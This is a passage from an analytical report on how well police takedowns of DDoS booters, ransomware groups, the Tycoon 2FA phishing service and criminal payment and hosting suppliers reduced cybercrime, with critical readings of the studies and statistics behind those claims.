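Christmas 2021 is a bigger problem for the estimates. Police seized nothing then, yet the Cambridge sensors recorded a fall of 37 percent, almost the same as the fall a year later. The models are meant to allow for the season, but in a two-year series each month occurs only twice, and one of the two Decembers included the seizures. One crude check is to measure the first wave against Christmas 2021 instead of the model's forecast. The effect then shrinks to about 4 percent in the Cambridge data and in the booters' totals, disappears in the NETSCOUT data, and grows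 to 54 percent in the AmpPot data.

That check is probably too strict, because something unusual may also have happened in 2021. Vu and colleagues point out that only the 2022 drop was significant in every source. They still treat their estimates as an upper bound on the seizures' effect, because some of the drop may have been seasonal. The seizures probably reduced attacks for a few weeks, but the size of the reduction is very uncertain.

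The evidence on the second wave is mixed too. The booters' totals rule out a change of much more than 9 percent in either direction. The AmpPot estimate is a 33 percent fall, with a range from a 58 percent fall to a 9 percent rise, so on that evidence alone the second wave might have worked quite well. However, no source shows a significant effect, and two of the four estimates are increases.

### Ten wholesale suppliers

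The warning page also received attack requests that computer programs were still sending to the seized booters. Some of these programs probably belonged to smaller booters that resell attacks. Vu and colleagues recorded about 70,500 of these automated sessions by the end of July 2023, and ten suppliers accounted for 97 percent of them. Four of the ten were also among the ten largest booters.

This looks like a choke point, as the closure of Webstresser had already suggested. But the log covers only seized domains, so the ten suppliers accounted for 97 percent of requests to seized booters, and their share of the whole market is unknown. The researchers also can't tell who sent the requests. A program sending them might belong to a reseller or to a customer with an expensive subscription. One user kept requesting attacks on a few targets months after the seizure, apparently without noticing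 that the attacks weren't happening.

Requests to the suppliers fell by about 80 percent within a week of the first wave, but attacks recovered. A choke point helps police only if the supplier stays closed or is hard to replace. Seizing a domain cut a supplier off from its resellers, but a supplier whose servers still worked could give them a new address.

Some suppliers may also have been out of reach. Police left one large booter alone because both its hosting and its domain were outside the United States. US companies had registered 88 percent of the domains seized in the first wave but only 69 percent in the second. The samples are small, but the drop suggests that some operators were moving to places where the FBI would find it harder to act.

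### Why attacks recovered when the booters didn't

Attacks returned to normal in six weeks, even though some booters lost at least three quarters of their visitors for months. The simplest explanation is that customers moved to other booters. The recovery came mostly from small new booters, none of which won a large share. Two booters that together claimed over half of all attacks survived both waves, but they grew no faster than before. This suggests that the displaced customers did not simply move to the market leaders, as many had in 2018.

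Visits are also a poor measure of attacks. Suppose a booter's heaviest users make 20 percent of the visits but launch 60 percent of the attacks. If only they follow it to a new address, it loses 80 percent of its traffic but only 40 percent of its attacks. Casual users may never look for the new site, while the heaviest users are probably the ones who read the Telegram channel. But messages on the seized booters' channels fell from about 1,000 to 300 a week over the two months after the first wave, which suggests that many people did lose interest.

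Seizures also left most of the means of attack in place. Kopp and colleagues stress that the badly configured computers used for reflection stayed online for anyone to exploit. One booter they had bought attacks from was back three days after the 2018 seizures, on a domain registered six months earlier, and it still accepted their old login.

AI would do little to speed up the return of experienced operators, who already come back within hours, but it might help newcomers more. If small new booters drive the recovery, an AI system that can write the website and manage the servers could make the pause after the next takedown shorter than six weeks. The seizures in this study came too early to test that.

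### Police decoys and the belief that booting is legal

Before the first wave, the NCA set up several fake booters for displaced customers to find. People who registered got a warning instead of an attack, and officers visited a few of them in person. The fake sites received about 7,000 visits in the two months around the seizures. On average, each attracted about four times as many visits as a seized or returning booter, but interest faded after roughly a week.

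The NCA revealed the decoys in March 2023, which may have mattered more than the visits. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* explains that the purpose was to undermine trust in the market. A customer who has heard about the decoys has to wonder whether the next booter belongs to the police. In the make-or-buy example, this would make it harder to trust any booter, including those that police can't reach.

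Vu and colleagues mention concerns about entrapment by decoy sites, and search engines may refuse to advertise a deceptive site even for the police. The decoys evidently did not prevent the recovery, but nobody has measured how much they reduced attacks, because they appeared at the same time as the seizures.

Attitudes do seem to have changed. The team read posts on Hack Forums from October 2022 to September 2023 and found more fear of arrest and far fewer claims that booting was legal or that police ignored it. Five years earlier, members had mostly talked about how unskilled British police were. But the sample was only 1,704 posts from 714 people, on a forum that had banned booter adverts years before. Some of the talk about the NCA was a response to the agency's own posts. People who still used booters may also have moved their conversations to Telegram.

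If beliefs about the law changed but the number of attacks did not, ignorance of the law was only part of the reason people used booters. The remaining customers may know that booting is illegal and consider the risk small. A warning would do little to deter them, but it could still deter people who have not yet bought an attack.

### Operation PowerOFF since 2024

Police have continued the campaign under the name Operation PowerOFF. In November 2024 they seized a popular site that reviewed DDoS services, and in December they seized 27 booters, arrested three operators and identified 300 users for further action. The NCA also asked Google to remove booters from its search results, where they now hardly appear. Like the closure of the Hack Forums section, this makes booters harder to find. In a later round coordinated from Poland, police arrested four administrators and seized nine domains,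 according to CIBERIA's *Takedown of a DDoS-as-a-Service Operation*.

The April 2026 round focused much more on customers. Paganini (2026), in *Operation PowerOFF*, reports that police seized 53 domains, arrested four suspects and obtained databases with more than 3 million user accounts. They aimed warnings at about 75,000 users, or about 2.5 percent of the accounts. If only 15 percent of the accounts had paid, as at Asylum Stresser, the warnings could have reached around one in six paying accounts.

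The Brussels Times' *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust* (2026) describes this as the start of a "prevention phase." This phase includes search adverts aimed at young people, the removal of more than 100 links from search results, and warnings attached to the cryptocurrency records of payments to booters. Earlier European campaigns had mixed results, which is a reason to doubt that the adverts will work, but police are now combining them with direct warnings to known users, as the NCA did in 2018.

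The booter NightmareStresser kept operating after US authorities seized one of its domains in 2022, and it eventually advertised itself as the longest-running service of its kind. When they seized it again in September 2026, Alaska Native News' *FBI Seizes DDoS-for-Hire Domains as Part of Continuing District of Alaska Crackdown* (2026) called it one of the longest-running in the world. Greig reports that, according to court documents, customers had used it for hundreds of attacks since 2022. The Justice Department would not say whether it had arrested anyone. If the operators are free, the earlier waves of takedowns suggest they could be back within days.

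Nobody appears to have published an evaluation of the takedowns since 2024 comparable to the study of the first two waves. The closest is a news report, *Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control* (Woollacott, 2026), which describes DDoS attacks as becoming less frequent but more intense. It attributes the lower numbers partly to law enforcement, and the intensity to very large networks of infected devices and hijacked cloud servers.

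The decline could have many causes, and separating them would require a model of what would have happened without the takedowns. But it resembles the outcome Vu and colleagues consider realistic, in which police can't end DDoS attacks but can turn a cheap mass-market crime into one committed by fewer, more skilled people. That would reduce the number of offenders but possibly increase the damage per attack, and total harm depends on both. A school would suffer fewer interruptions from its own pupils, while a large company might face attacks that a $20 booter could not have launched.

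## What action against ransomware and phishing services achieved

Researchers' sensors don't detect ransomware attacks, so the fullest public record of them is the lists of victims that the criminals publish. Many groups copy a victim's files before locking them and threaten to publish the copies on a leak site, where they usually name the victims who have refused to pay. In *What To Do Against Ransomware?*, Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues used these lists to study what groups did after police and others acted against them.

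### What ransomware groups did next

The study covers 12,250 victims of 134 groups up to 4 March 2024. The team searched for five kinds of intervention: arrests, sanctions, frozen cryptocurrency, the release of a tool that unlocks victims' files, and the takedown of a leak-site server. It found 29 cases, but in 12 of them the group had already closed or changed its name, leaving 17 in which the intervention could have made a difference.

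| Intervention | Came too late | Group continued | Group closed | Group rebranded |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Arrests | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Sanctions | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Frozen cryptocurrency | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Unlocking tool | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Server takedown | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Server takedown with other measures | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 8 | 7 | 2 |

Server takedowns look the most effective. Groups closed after five of the eight takedowns that came in time, but after only two of the nine other interventions. Yet nine of the 13 police officers, prosecutors and security experts the team interviewed expected such takedowns to be merely symbolic.

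The seven closures are less impressive than they first appear. The study seems to count Egregor twice, once for the arrests of affiliates and once for the loss of its server, although the two events were only six days apart. It also seems to count DarkSide, whose operators may have taken the server down themselves and which the study elsewhere lists as having rebranded.

The comparison is also weak because Meurs and colleagues had no control group and say they tested the closures against a baseline of zero. Their p-value for rebranding, 0.2078, instead matches a baseline of 5 percent. Either baseline is too low, because ransomware groups often close without police action. The study cites a Chainalysis estimate that the average strain lasted only 70 days in 2022. If 30 percent of these groups would have closed anyway, chance alone would produce seven or more closures in 17 cases more than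 a fifth of the time. The right baseline is hard to choose, because police tend to target the groups with the most victims, which may last longer than most.

For groups that continued, the study compares the number of victims before and after the intervention. The average fell, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the two periods differed greatly in length. LockBit, for example, named 1,574 victims before police seized its servers in February 2024 and 19 in the two weeks of data after the seizure. The second total is 99 percent lower, but LockBit had been naming about 19 victims a week since the previous June, so its weekly rate fell by roughly half.

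ALPHV, also known as BlackCat, named 687 victims before an FBI-led operation in December 2023 and 64 in the following 11 weeks. That is about six a week, only slightly below its average since late 2021. Within days of the end of the study's data, ALPHV's operators shut it down and apparently kept a large ransom that they partly owed to an affiliate. The study counts a group as having continued if it has even one new victim after an intervention, so it would count ALPHV that way even if the data ran longer. It also counts Avaddon as having continued, although Avaddon shut down about five months after the release of an unlocking tool. The count of closures therefore leaves out groups that continued for a while before shutting down.

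Meurs and colleagues recommend frequent small interventions over a single large one. That may be good advice, but their 17 cases were too few to compare the two approaches, and most of the closures in the table followed takedowns or combined operations.

### Effects on one group and on ransomware as a whole

*Assessing the Impact of Ransomware Interventions and Countermeasures*, by Smeets, MacColl and colleagues, separates effects on the targeted group from effects on the wider ecosystem, because closing a group achieves little if its affiliates all join a rival the next day. The paper is the fourth Pharos report from the research organisation Virtual Routes and RUSI, a British defence and security think tank. It grades an intervention on severity, scope, longevity and reversibility (how long the damage lasted and whether criminals could undo it), and signalling value (what other criminals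 learned from it).

Smeets and colleagues illustrate the framework with REvil, Emotet, Hive and LockBit. The assessments in this table are this report's own rough application of the same distinction.

| Target | Main action | Effect on the target | Wider effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| REvil, 2021–22 | Hacked servers, an unlocking tool, arrests | Named no new victims after October 2021 | Some members apparently carried on under other names |
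| Emotet, 2021 | Police took over its servers and removed it from infected computers | Returned after about ten months | Its criminal customers had to find other ways into networks |
| Hive, 2023 | Infiltration, keys for victims, seized servers | Never returned under that name | Its code reportedly passed to another group |
| LockBit, 2024 | Infiltration, seized servers, exposure | Returned within a week, much weaker | Affiliates moved to rivals |

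REvil shows how hard it can be to attribute a ransomware group's collapse to one action. Ducklin's *REvil ransomware gang allegedly forced offline by law enforcement counterattacks* relays a Reuters report that several countries had hacked the group and knocked it offline. Meurs and colleagues date the takedown to 21 October 2021, but REvil had named its last victim five days earlier. An unlocking tool had also been released in September, and US authorities had reportedly been inside the group's servers before the takedown, so any of these events could have ended it. Arrests came later and may have mattered more as a signal, particularly in Russia, where ransomware criminals had little reason to expect them. S-RM (2025), a security consultancy, notes that a Russian court sentenced four members to prison in October 2024.

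Emotet was malicious software that infected computers through email, and its operators sold other criminals, including ransomware groups, access to those computers. Taking over such a supplier could in principle disrupt many groups at once. But the disruption of Emotet was reversible, because most of the people behind it were still free and could rebuild.

The operation against Hive is the strongest evidence that action can affect a single group. The FBI spent about seven months inside Hive's network and gave victims keys to unlock their files before the seizure in January 2023. US authorities said this spared victims $130 million in ransom demands. That figure comes from the people who ran the operation and probably overstates the money saved, since many victims would have refused to pay or negotiated a lower price. But the keys still helped victims get their files back, and they would keep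 that benefit even if every Hive affiliate joined another group.

Affiliates could move from one ransomware service to another. The FBI, for example, wanted Mikhail Matveev for his alleged part in both Hive and LockBit. Russian police arrested him in November 2024.

### Operation Cronos

LockBit was the biggest ransomware group of 2023. Intel 471's *Assessing the Disruptions of Ransomware Gangs* estimates that it had perhaps as many as 7,000 victims. In Operation Cronos, Britain's NCA, the FBI and police from several other countries secretly broke into LockBit's systems, then took them over on 19 February 2024. They obtained its source code, negotiation records and decryption keys.

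Affiliates who tried to log in found a message from the police, who now had details of their attacks and might contact them. Over the following days, investigators used LockBit's leak site, including its countdown clocks, to publish affiliates' usernames and information about the group. They also announced that they had found data belonging to victims who had paid to have it deleted.

This probably did more lasting damage than the loss of the servers, which LockBit could replace. Affiliates have to trust the operator to keep their records safe, and victims who pay have to believe that the criminals will keep their promises. After Cronos, affiliates had good reason to go elsewhere and victims had good reason not to pay.

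LockBit had a new leak site within a week of the police action. According to Trend Micro's *Pushing the Outer Limits* (2024), the group tried to look unaffected but inflated its victim numbers. Trend Micro also examined a complete rewrite of the ransomware that LockBit had been developing when the police acted. With a replacement already under way, LockBit could plausibly have recovered from a purely technical disruption.

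According to Security Magazine's *Countering ransomware*, US prosecutors unsealed an indictment in May 2024 alleging that LockBit's leader, known as LockBitSupp, was Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian. Britain, the US and Australia imposed sanctions on him. In October, investigators posted new announcements on LockBit's old leak site. Arete, an incident response company, reports that police had arrested a suspected LockBit developer in France and a suspected organiser of its infrastructure in Spain.

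The NCA reported in May 2024 that LockBit's monthly attacks in the UK had fallen by 73 percent since the operation. Police were assessing their own work, but payment data also suggest a decline. Chainalysis estimated that LockBit's income was about 79 percent lower in the second half of 2024 than in the first. Since the first half included four months after the takedown, much of the decline must have come later, perhaps because of the indictment or because affiliates left gradually. The database leaked in May 2025 also shows that LockBit earned little from the cheap programme it had opened, but it does not show LockBit's other income.

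Other groups took over some of the business. SC Media describes new groups emerging at an unprecedented rate, and some affiliates apparently began to work alone. Qilin was one of the groups that gained. Its count of named victims started to rise after the action against BlackCat and almost doubled in February, the month of Cronos. That timing is consistent with affiliates moving to Qilin from the disrupted groups, but Qilin was then too small to have absorbed most of LockBit's affiliates that month.

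Recorded Future's *Dark Covenant 3.0* reports that ransomware operators and affiliates are increasingly paranoid and are moving towards decentralised operations to avoid surveillance by both Western and Russian authorities. Paranoia makes it harder for strangers to do business, so operators and affiliates should have to do more to establish trust. But it also makes them harder to infiltrate, so another operation like Operation Cronos may be more difficult.

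### Ransoms fell while claimed attacks rose

Payments across all groups give a better idea of the effect on ransomware as a whole. These are Chainalysis's estimates:

| Year | Payments traced | Share of victims who paid |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2022 | not compared here | 78.9% |
| 2023 | $1.23 billion | 72.2% |
| 2024 | $892 million | 62.8% |
| 2025 | about $820 million so far | 28% |

TechRadar's *Ransomware payments drop to record low, even as attacks surge* gives the same rates as the table for the last two years. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives slightly different ones, 63.8 and 28.8 percent, but the difference is small compared with the fall in the rate.

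Ransomware payments probably did not fall from 2024 to 2025. According to The Record, Chainalysis first estimated the 2024 total at $813 million, then raised it to $892 million as it found more payments. Chainalysis expects its 2025 total to grow in the same way, to about $900 million. The 8 percent decline reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* comes from comparing the first estimate for 2025 with the revised one for 2024. The first estimate for 2025 was about 1 percent higher than the first estimate for 2024.

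The fall from 2023 to 2024 is much larger, at 27 percent, and revisions are unlikely to erase it. It came the year after the FBI's action against ALPHV and the same year as Operation Cronos. The share of victims who paid fell by about 13 percent in relative terms, which would explain a little under half of the decline. The rest must have come from fewer attacks or smaller payments, as one would expect if police had disrupted the groups best at extracting large ransoms. But ransom payments may have been unusually high in 2023, in which case some of the fall would have happened anyway.

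In 2025 the number of attacks that groups claimed rose by 50 percent. If takedowns had reduced the capacity for attacks, the reduction had not lasted, at least by this measure. Total payments stayed roughly flat because far fewer victims paid. Taking the figures at face value, the number of payments changed by a factor of

1.5 × (28 ÷ 62.8) ≈ 0.67

so it fell by about a third. For the total to stay near $900 million, the average payment must have risen by about half. The median rose much more, from $12,738 to $59,556, which suggests that many of the missing payments were small ones.

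There is some reason to doubt these figures. The share of victims who paid had been falling by seven to nine points a year, then fell by almost 35. Victims may have suddenly changed their behaviour, but ransomware groups may also have changed what they counted as a victim. For example, if 60 out of 100 real victims pay and groups then add 50 invented names to their leak sites, claimed attacks rise by 50 percent and the payment rate falls from 60 to 40 percent, even though the number of real victims and the number who paid are unchanged.

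Google, for example, describes criminals using the Babuk 2.0 name who invented, exaggerated or reposted claims. It expects such claims to have affected the totals at least slightly, but gives no figure. Cl0p had the third most active leak site of 2025, but most of its victims suffered data theft without ransomware. FunkSec, briefly the most active of all, often just stole data from websites. Victims of such attacks have less reason to pay, because they can still use their computers.

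### Takedowns compared with refusal to pay

Victims' refusal to pay probably did more than takedowns to hold down ransoms in 2025. Unlike a single police operation, it reduces the income of every ransomware seller at once, and affiliates still face it when they move from one service to another, such as from LockBit to Qilin.

The effects of takedowns and of victims' refusal to pay are hard to separate, however, because takedowns can encourage refusal. Operation Cronos gave victims evidence that paying did not guarantee deletion of their stolen data. Chainalysis also credits the disruption of large groups with scattering ransomware into many small operations. Some of these use poorly designed programs, and victims who can unlock their files with a free tool have much less reason to pay. Other likely reasons for refusal have little to do with takedowns, including better recovery after attacks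 and stronger pressure from regulators. Sanctions seem less important, because S-RM judges that they tend to do little to limit payments.

Ransomware groups have adapted by targeting larger victims. Infosecurity Magazine adds that they may be getting higher payments by contacting a victim's employees and customers, and by searching the stolen data for material to use in threats. AI is good at sorting stolen data, as the extortionist with 17 victims found, so it could partly offset the effect of victims refusing to pay.

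Refusing to pay a ransom also doesn't stop the attack itself. The attack on Jaguar Land Rover caused more than $2.5 billion in economic damage, about three times the total of all ransoms traced in 2025. If the share of victims who pay halves and an affiliate uses AI to attack twice as many companies, his income stays the same but the number of damaged companies doubles.

### Three measurements of the Tycoon 2FA takedown

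Phishing emails are easier to count than ransomware attacks, but different companies receive different ones, so their counts can differ. By mid-2025 the phishing service Tycoon 2FA accounted for about 62 percent of the phishing attempts that Microsoft blocked. On 4 March 2026 Microsoft, Europol, police in six countries and a group of security companies acted against the service, and Microsoft seized 330 domains. CyberScoop's *Global coalition dismantles Tycoon 2FA phishing kit* (2026) reports that the service cost $350 a month and quotes a researcher from Proofpoint, one of the partners, who expected a significant decrease in attacks.

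Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) reports that by June the volume of Tycoon emails was down 92 percent. The baseline for that figure is the monthly average for the second half of 2025. Working backwards from Microsoft's percentages gives the approximate volume for each month:

| Period | Tycoon 2FA emails |
|---|---:|
| July–December 2025, monthly average | 15.1 million |
| January 2026 | 6.0 million |
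| February | 8.7 million |
| March, when the seizure took place | 7.4 million |
| April | 5.8 million |
| May | 1.5 million |
| June | 1.2 million |

Tycoon's volume had therefore fallen by about 40 percent before the seizure, though a chart in Microsoft's previous quarterly report shows higher volumes for early 2026, which would make that fall smaller. Microsoft suggests that the January drop may have been partly seasonal and partly due to its action against RedVDS, which many Tycoon customers used. Even measured from February, the fall by June was about 86 percent.

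Two companies that did not take part in the operation saw different results at first. CrowdStrike's *Tycoon2FA Phishing-as-a-Service Platform Persists Following Takedown* found that Tycoon activity among its customers dropped to 25 percent of its earlier level on 4 and 5 March, then returned to normal. Okta's *Tycoon 2FA phishing actors disperse, branch into new attacks* (2026) reports 885 attempts in the month before the seizure, 1,470 from then until the end of March, and 631 in April. Okta had counted 11,199 in July 2025, so attempts in its data had already fallen by 92 percent before the seizure. The match with Microsoft's figure is a coincidence, but it shows how easily someone comparing activity before and after a takedown can mistake an earlier decline for the takedown's effect.

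The three accounts are compatible if Tycoon recovered quickly and then declined. CrowdStrike described only the first weeks, and Okta's figures stop in April, while the largest drop Microsoft recorded came in May. Microsoft's count of emails may also understate the initial damage to Tycoon, because many messages sent in March led to pages that no longer worked.

The cause of the slump is less clear. By late March, Tycoon had lost Cloudflare's protection, which had made its pages harder to scan and remove, and was moving between other hosts. Customers may have tired of a $350 service that kept breaking. If so, the seizure worked mainly by making the service harder to maintain over several weeks. That would fit booter operators' accounts of their work, but no published analysis separates this effect from Tycoon's existing decline.

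Tycoon's operators used generative AI to make decoy pages, which the service showed to visitors who failed its location checks. CrowdStrike found that they were still producing these pages at their usual pace after the seizure. AI evidently helped with a part of the product that was already easy to replace, but it could not give the service a dependable host or restore its reputation.

### Where phishing customers went

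According to Microsoft, no single service had replaced Tycoon at a comparable scale by June. Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2026) found that two established rivals, Mamba 2FA and EvilProxy, became more active after the seizure, as did the newer Sneaky 2FA and Whisper 2FA. Some customers also had modified copies of Tycoon's code that they could keep running themselves. Both accounts can be right, because customers may have spread across many services without any one of them reaching Tycoon's scale.

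Phishing pages that begin with a CAPTCHA, a test that keeps out automated scanners, provide a rough check on whether Tycoon's customers moved to rival services. Tycoon ran 76 percent of these sites in December 2025, 41 percent in March and 12 percent in June. If its share of emails was similar, emails leading to its rivals' CAPTCHA pages rose from about 2.5 million in December to 7 million in March, then fell to 1.9 million in June. The increase by March suggests that customers did move, though some of it may have come before the seizure. The rivals had lost that increase by June, at least in this kind of phishing.

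Some customers seem to have changed methods instead. Okta found strong similarities between old Tycoon campaigns and newer ones that trick people into approving a login with a device code, the technique EvilTokens sold. Barracuda found one such campaign that contained Tycoon's code, including its many unusual motivational comments. These findings suggest that particular offenders switched, but they don't show how many customers did.

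The effect on phishing as a whole was small. Microsoft counted 2.9 billion phishing emails in January 2026 and 2.4 billion in June. Even measured from its 2025 average, Tycoon's decline accounts for less than 3 percent of that fall. Tycoon accounted for a little over 30 million emails in its largest reported month, about 1 percent of the January total. The 62 percent figure must therefore refer to a much narrower category of phishing, and it is not evidence that the seizure removed most phishing attempts.

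### Earlier seizures and the platforms that followed

Microsoft's *Inside Tycoon2FA* (2026) also attributes Tycoon's own rise to the disruption of two other services, Caffeine and RaccoonO365. Customers may well have moved to Tycoon from Caffeine. The disruption of RaccoonO365 can't explain how Tycoon reached 62 percent by mid-2025, because Microsoft didn't seize RaccoonO365's domains until September. The seizure could have contributed to Tycoon's peak in November, although Okta recorded a decline over the same months.

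The RaccoonO365 case led to its developer's arrest, but the Tycoon operation had not led to one when Microsoft announced it. Microsoft says sustained pressure has made many operators restrict access or close. Tycoon's operator, who had been in contact with RaccoonO365's developer, refused to sell to Microsoft's investigators without an introduction from someone he trusted. Such caution protects a seller from the police but also turns away beginners without contacts, so enforcement may reduce the number of offenders even when the service survives. There seem to be no published figures for how many RaccoonO365 customers stopped phishing.

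British police and their partners targeted customers more directly when they took down LabHost, a phishing-as-a-service business, in April 2024. They arrested 37 people around the world and warned as many as 800 users. This resembles the later approach to booters, and it could deter people whom a seized domain would only inconvenience. But without a count of phishing before and after, it is impossible to say how much crime the arrests and warnings prevented.

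Google and the FBI acted against the phishing kit Outsider Enterprise in mid-2026, but it survived, which is a reason for caution. Mascellino reports that the kit generated 700 new pages after the disruption. Losses could still have fallen, since a page count doesn't measure how many people received a link or entered their card details.

In October 2026 Microsoft acted against three connected services used by Chinese-speaking criminals (Greig, 2026, *Microsoft takes down 3 major phishing platforms used by Chinese cybercriminals*). CoGUI and Iron Man supplied fake websites and messages, and YAM Store was a marketplace for compromised or fraudulently obtained Microsoft and Google accounts. Microsoft seized domains under a US court order and disabled more than 20,000 accounts connected to YAM Store. It said the three services had enabled over 750 million messages to its customers since January.

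That is nearly 80 million a month, about five times Tycoon's average in late 2025. The figure can still be consistent with Microsoft's finding in July that nothing had replaced Tycoon at a similar scale, because the two services did different work. Tycoon specialised in getting past the login codes that protect work accounts, while Iron Man's 2,300 ready-made pages imitated postal companies, traffic fine offices, banks and similar organisations. Someone who needed Tycoon for invoice fraud could not easily have used a fake parcel notice instead.

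Many of CoGUI's customers had moved to Iron Man by the middle of 2026, before Microsoft acted against either. Seizing both at once prevented customers of one from switching to the other, and disabling accounts may have affected customers of other phishing services too. Microsoft has not given phishing volumes for the weeks after the action. A fall in email volume alone would not show that phishing had fallen overall, because these kits also send text messages, which Microsoft's email filters don't cover.

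## Cutting off payments, hosting and access to AI models

Tycoon 2FA's largest recorded drop came weeks after it lost Cloudflare's protection, which suggests that losing a supplier can hurt a criminal service more than losing a domain. Many sellers depend on banks and exchanges to handle their money, hosting companies to run their servers and, increasingly, AI developers to provide models. Whether any of these suppliers is a useful choke point depends on how few companies offer the same service, how quickly criminals can replace it, and whether anyone is able and willing to cut it off.

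### The banks behind spam

Around 2011, many spam emails advertised goods such as counterfeit medicines and pirated software, which people bought with credit cards. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, describe how their group had placed orders with the advertised shops to see which banks received the money. Three banks handled payments for the sites advertised in more than 95 percent of the spam. A spammer could rent a server from any of thousands of companies and buy a new domain for a few dollars. But replacing a merchant account, which lets a business take card payments, could take weeks, and many banks refused such customers.

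*Priceless* examines what happened when companies began to attack these accounts. A drug or software company would buy its own product from a suspicious site, see which bank took the money, and report it to Visa or MasterCard, which could fine the bank if it did nothing. In all but a handful of cases, the account disappeared within 30 days. The researchers kept buying from the same sellers over two years and recorded what happened to the next order after an account went out of use:

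| Next order | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No later order succeeded | 18% | 21% |

A complaint usually forced the seller to change banks. This was expensive because banks hold back part of a risky merchant's revenue for months to cover refunds, and a seller who was forced out could lose more than $1 million. But complaints barely changed the chance that sales would stop altogether. Software sellers stopped 38 percent of the time after a complaint and 18 percent of the time without one, but only 16 of their accounts drew complaints, so the difference could be due to chance. Drug sellers were slightly less likely to stop after a complaint than without one.

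The software market as a whole provides better evidence. In late 2011 one large manufacturer complained about every group of sellers it could find, then about each new account they opened. One group told its spammers that its bank had stopped working, and a forum member soon wrote that all the software programmes had closed. Two programmes survived by dropping that manufacturer's products, which left the manufacturer with no grounds to complain. A Latvian bank that served the sellers also collapsed that November for unrelated reasons. This probably added to the damage, but it can't explain why sellers had so much trouble at the banks they tried next.

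Some drug sellers responded by phoning first-time buyers or asking for identity documents, to keep out investigators. This also kept out customers, and one spammer complained that only about 10 percent of his orders now went through. Other sellers disguised their sales as groceries or cosmetics. Close to 90 percent of the drug sales carried the correct category code in 2010, but by mid-2012 nearly 70 percent carried a false one.

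Criminals have kept looking for ways around payment cutoffs. McCoy's *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* describes payment processors that share blacklists of suspected investigators. Recorded Future's *Market Opportunities and Advanced Strategies Increase the Impact and Resilience* finds that fake online shops still go to great lengths to hide which merchant accounts they use, which suggests that they cannot easily do without cards.

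Services that make fake nude pictures are probably the AI services most exposed to pressure on payments, because their customers are ordinary people who expect to pay by card. But the software campaign succeeded because a rich company had a legal right to complain and kept complaining. A woman whose classmate has made a fake picture of her may not know which site he used, so card networks, police or campaigners would have to keep making the test purchases for her.

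### PayPal and the booters

Karami and colleagues worked with PayPal to try a similar approach against booters. They monitored 23 booters that relied on PayPal for at least half of a six-week period in spring 2014, then reported the booters' accounts to PayPal. PayPal froze the accounts it confirmed, along with any money in them, and looked for more.

The average PayPal account lasted about eight days before the reports began and about three days afterwards. PayPal was unavailable 20 percent of the time before the reports and 63 percent afterwards. If every customer who found it unavailable had given up, sales would have fallen by a little over half. Some presumably waited or paid another way, so the real loss was probably smaller. Seven of the 23 booters closed, and at least one blamed PayPal, but booters often close anyway and the study had no comparison group.

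Most of the others added Bitcoin or another payment method, but many kept opening PayPal accounts that they expected to lose. This is good evidence that the alternatives were worse for business. Lizard Stresser's trouble selling subscriptions for Bitcoin alone is consistent with this.

The effect on attacks is unknown, because the study didn't count them. About a hundred booters were still operating in late 2022, so losing easy card payments evidently did not destroy the market. It may have kept the market smaller by putting off teenagers who had a PayPal account but didn't know how to buy Bitcoin. That barrier has probably weakened as cryptocurrency has become more familiar.

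Karami and colleagues argue that payments from the public to criminals are easier to disrupt than payments between criminals, who are willing to learn an awkward system or use a disreputable one. This distinction applies well beyond booters. A phishing kit developer, who sells to other criminals, has much less to fear from a card network than someone who sells counterfeit pills to the public.

### Ransoms and cryptocurrency exchanges

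*A Tale of Two Markets* (Oosthoek, Cable and Smaragdakis, 2022) looked for choke points in 13,497 ransom payments worth $101 million. It compared ransomware-as-a-service with commodity ransomware. One person or a small team typically writes commodity ransomware, spreads it widely and asks every victim for the same amount.

| | Commodity ransomware | Ransomware-as-a-service |
|---|---:|---:|
| Groups | 71 | 16 |
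| Payments | 4,799 | 8,698 |
| Total | $5.5 million | $95.7 million |
| Average payment | about $1,100 | about $11,000 |

Commodity groups were easier to investigate because they often collected hundreds of payments at one Bitcoin address and moved the money slowly. They also had no consistent way of laundering it, and many sent it to exchanges that might keep useful records. Ransomware-as-a-service groups usually moved a payment within minutes or hours, mostly to fraudulent exchanges or to mixers, which combine many people's coins to hide who owns them. Commodity groups' payments, though easier to trace and disrupt, made up only about 5 percent of the money.

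This comparison has some weaknesses. One early group, Locky, owned 98 percent of the ransomware-as-a-service addresses, so the figures on how such groups use addresses mostly describe Locky. The researchers also followed the money only to its first destination. A ransom that went through a mixer could still have reached an ordinary exchange later.

They found that payments went through far fewer places on the victims' side. Payments usually started only one or two steps from a reputable exchange such as Coinbase or Kraken, because victims have to buy the cryptocurrency somewhere. Governments could intervene at these exchanges without having to find the criminals. But a rule that stopped these purchases would hurt companies trying to recover their files, and some would look for a less reputable way to pay.

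Sanctions are meant to close the exchanges that criminals use, but their effect is hard to measure. *A Tale of Two Markets* cites earlier work in which criminals were already using fraudulent exchanges less, so a decline after a sanction could simply continue that trend. Criminals may also move their money another way at a higher price. If an affiliate's usual exchange closes and the next one charges an extra 10 percent, he loses $1,600 on a $16,000 share of a ransom. That is nearly four times the average price of access to a network, but he still has $14,400 and little reason to stop.

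### A host with hundreds of suppliers

A bulletproof host rents servers to criminals and ignores complaints of abuse. Dutch and Thai police seized one of the largest, MaxiDed, in May 2018. Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues analysed more than seven years of its records in *Platforms in Everything*.

MaxiDed ran a marketplace on which other merchants offered servers that they rented from legitimate hosting companies. It owned no network and took 20 percent of each sale. The listings stated which kinds of abuse a customer could commit. The servers came from 394 hosting companies, most of which probably did not know that they were supplying the marketplace. Fifteen of them supplied half of the servers that customers bought for abuse, but they were a poor choke point because merchants could switch to any of the hundreds of others and outsiders would have had trouble identifying the 15.

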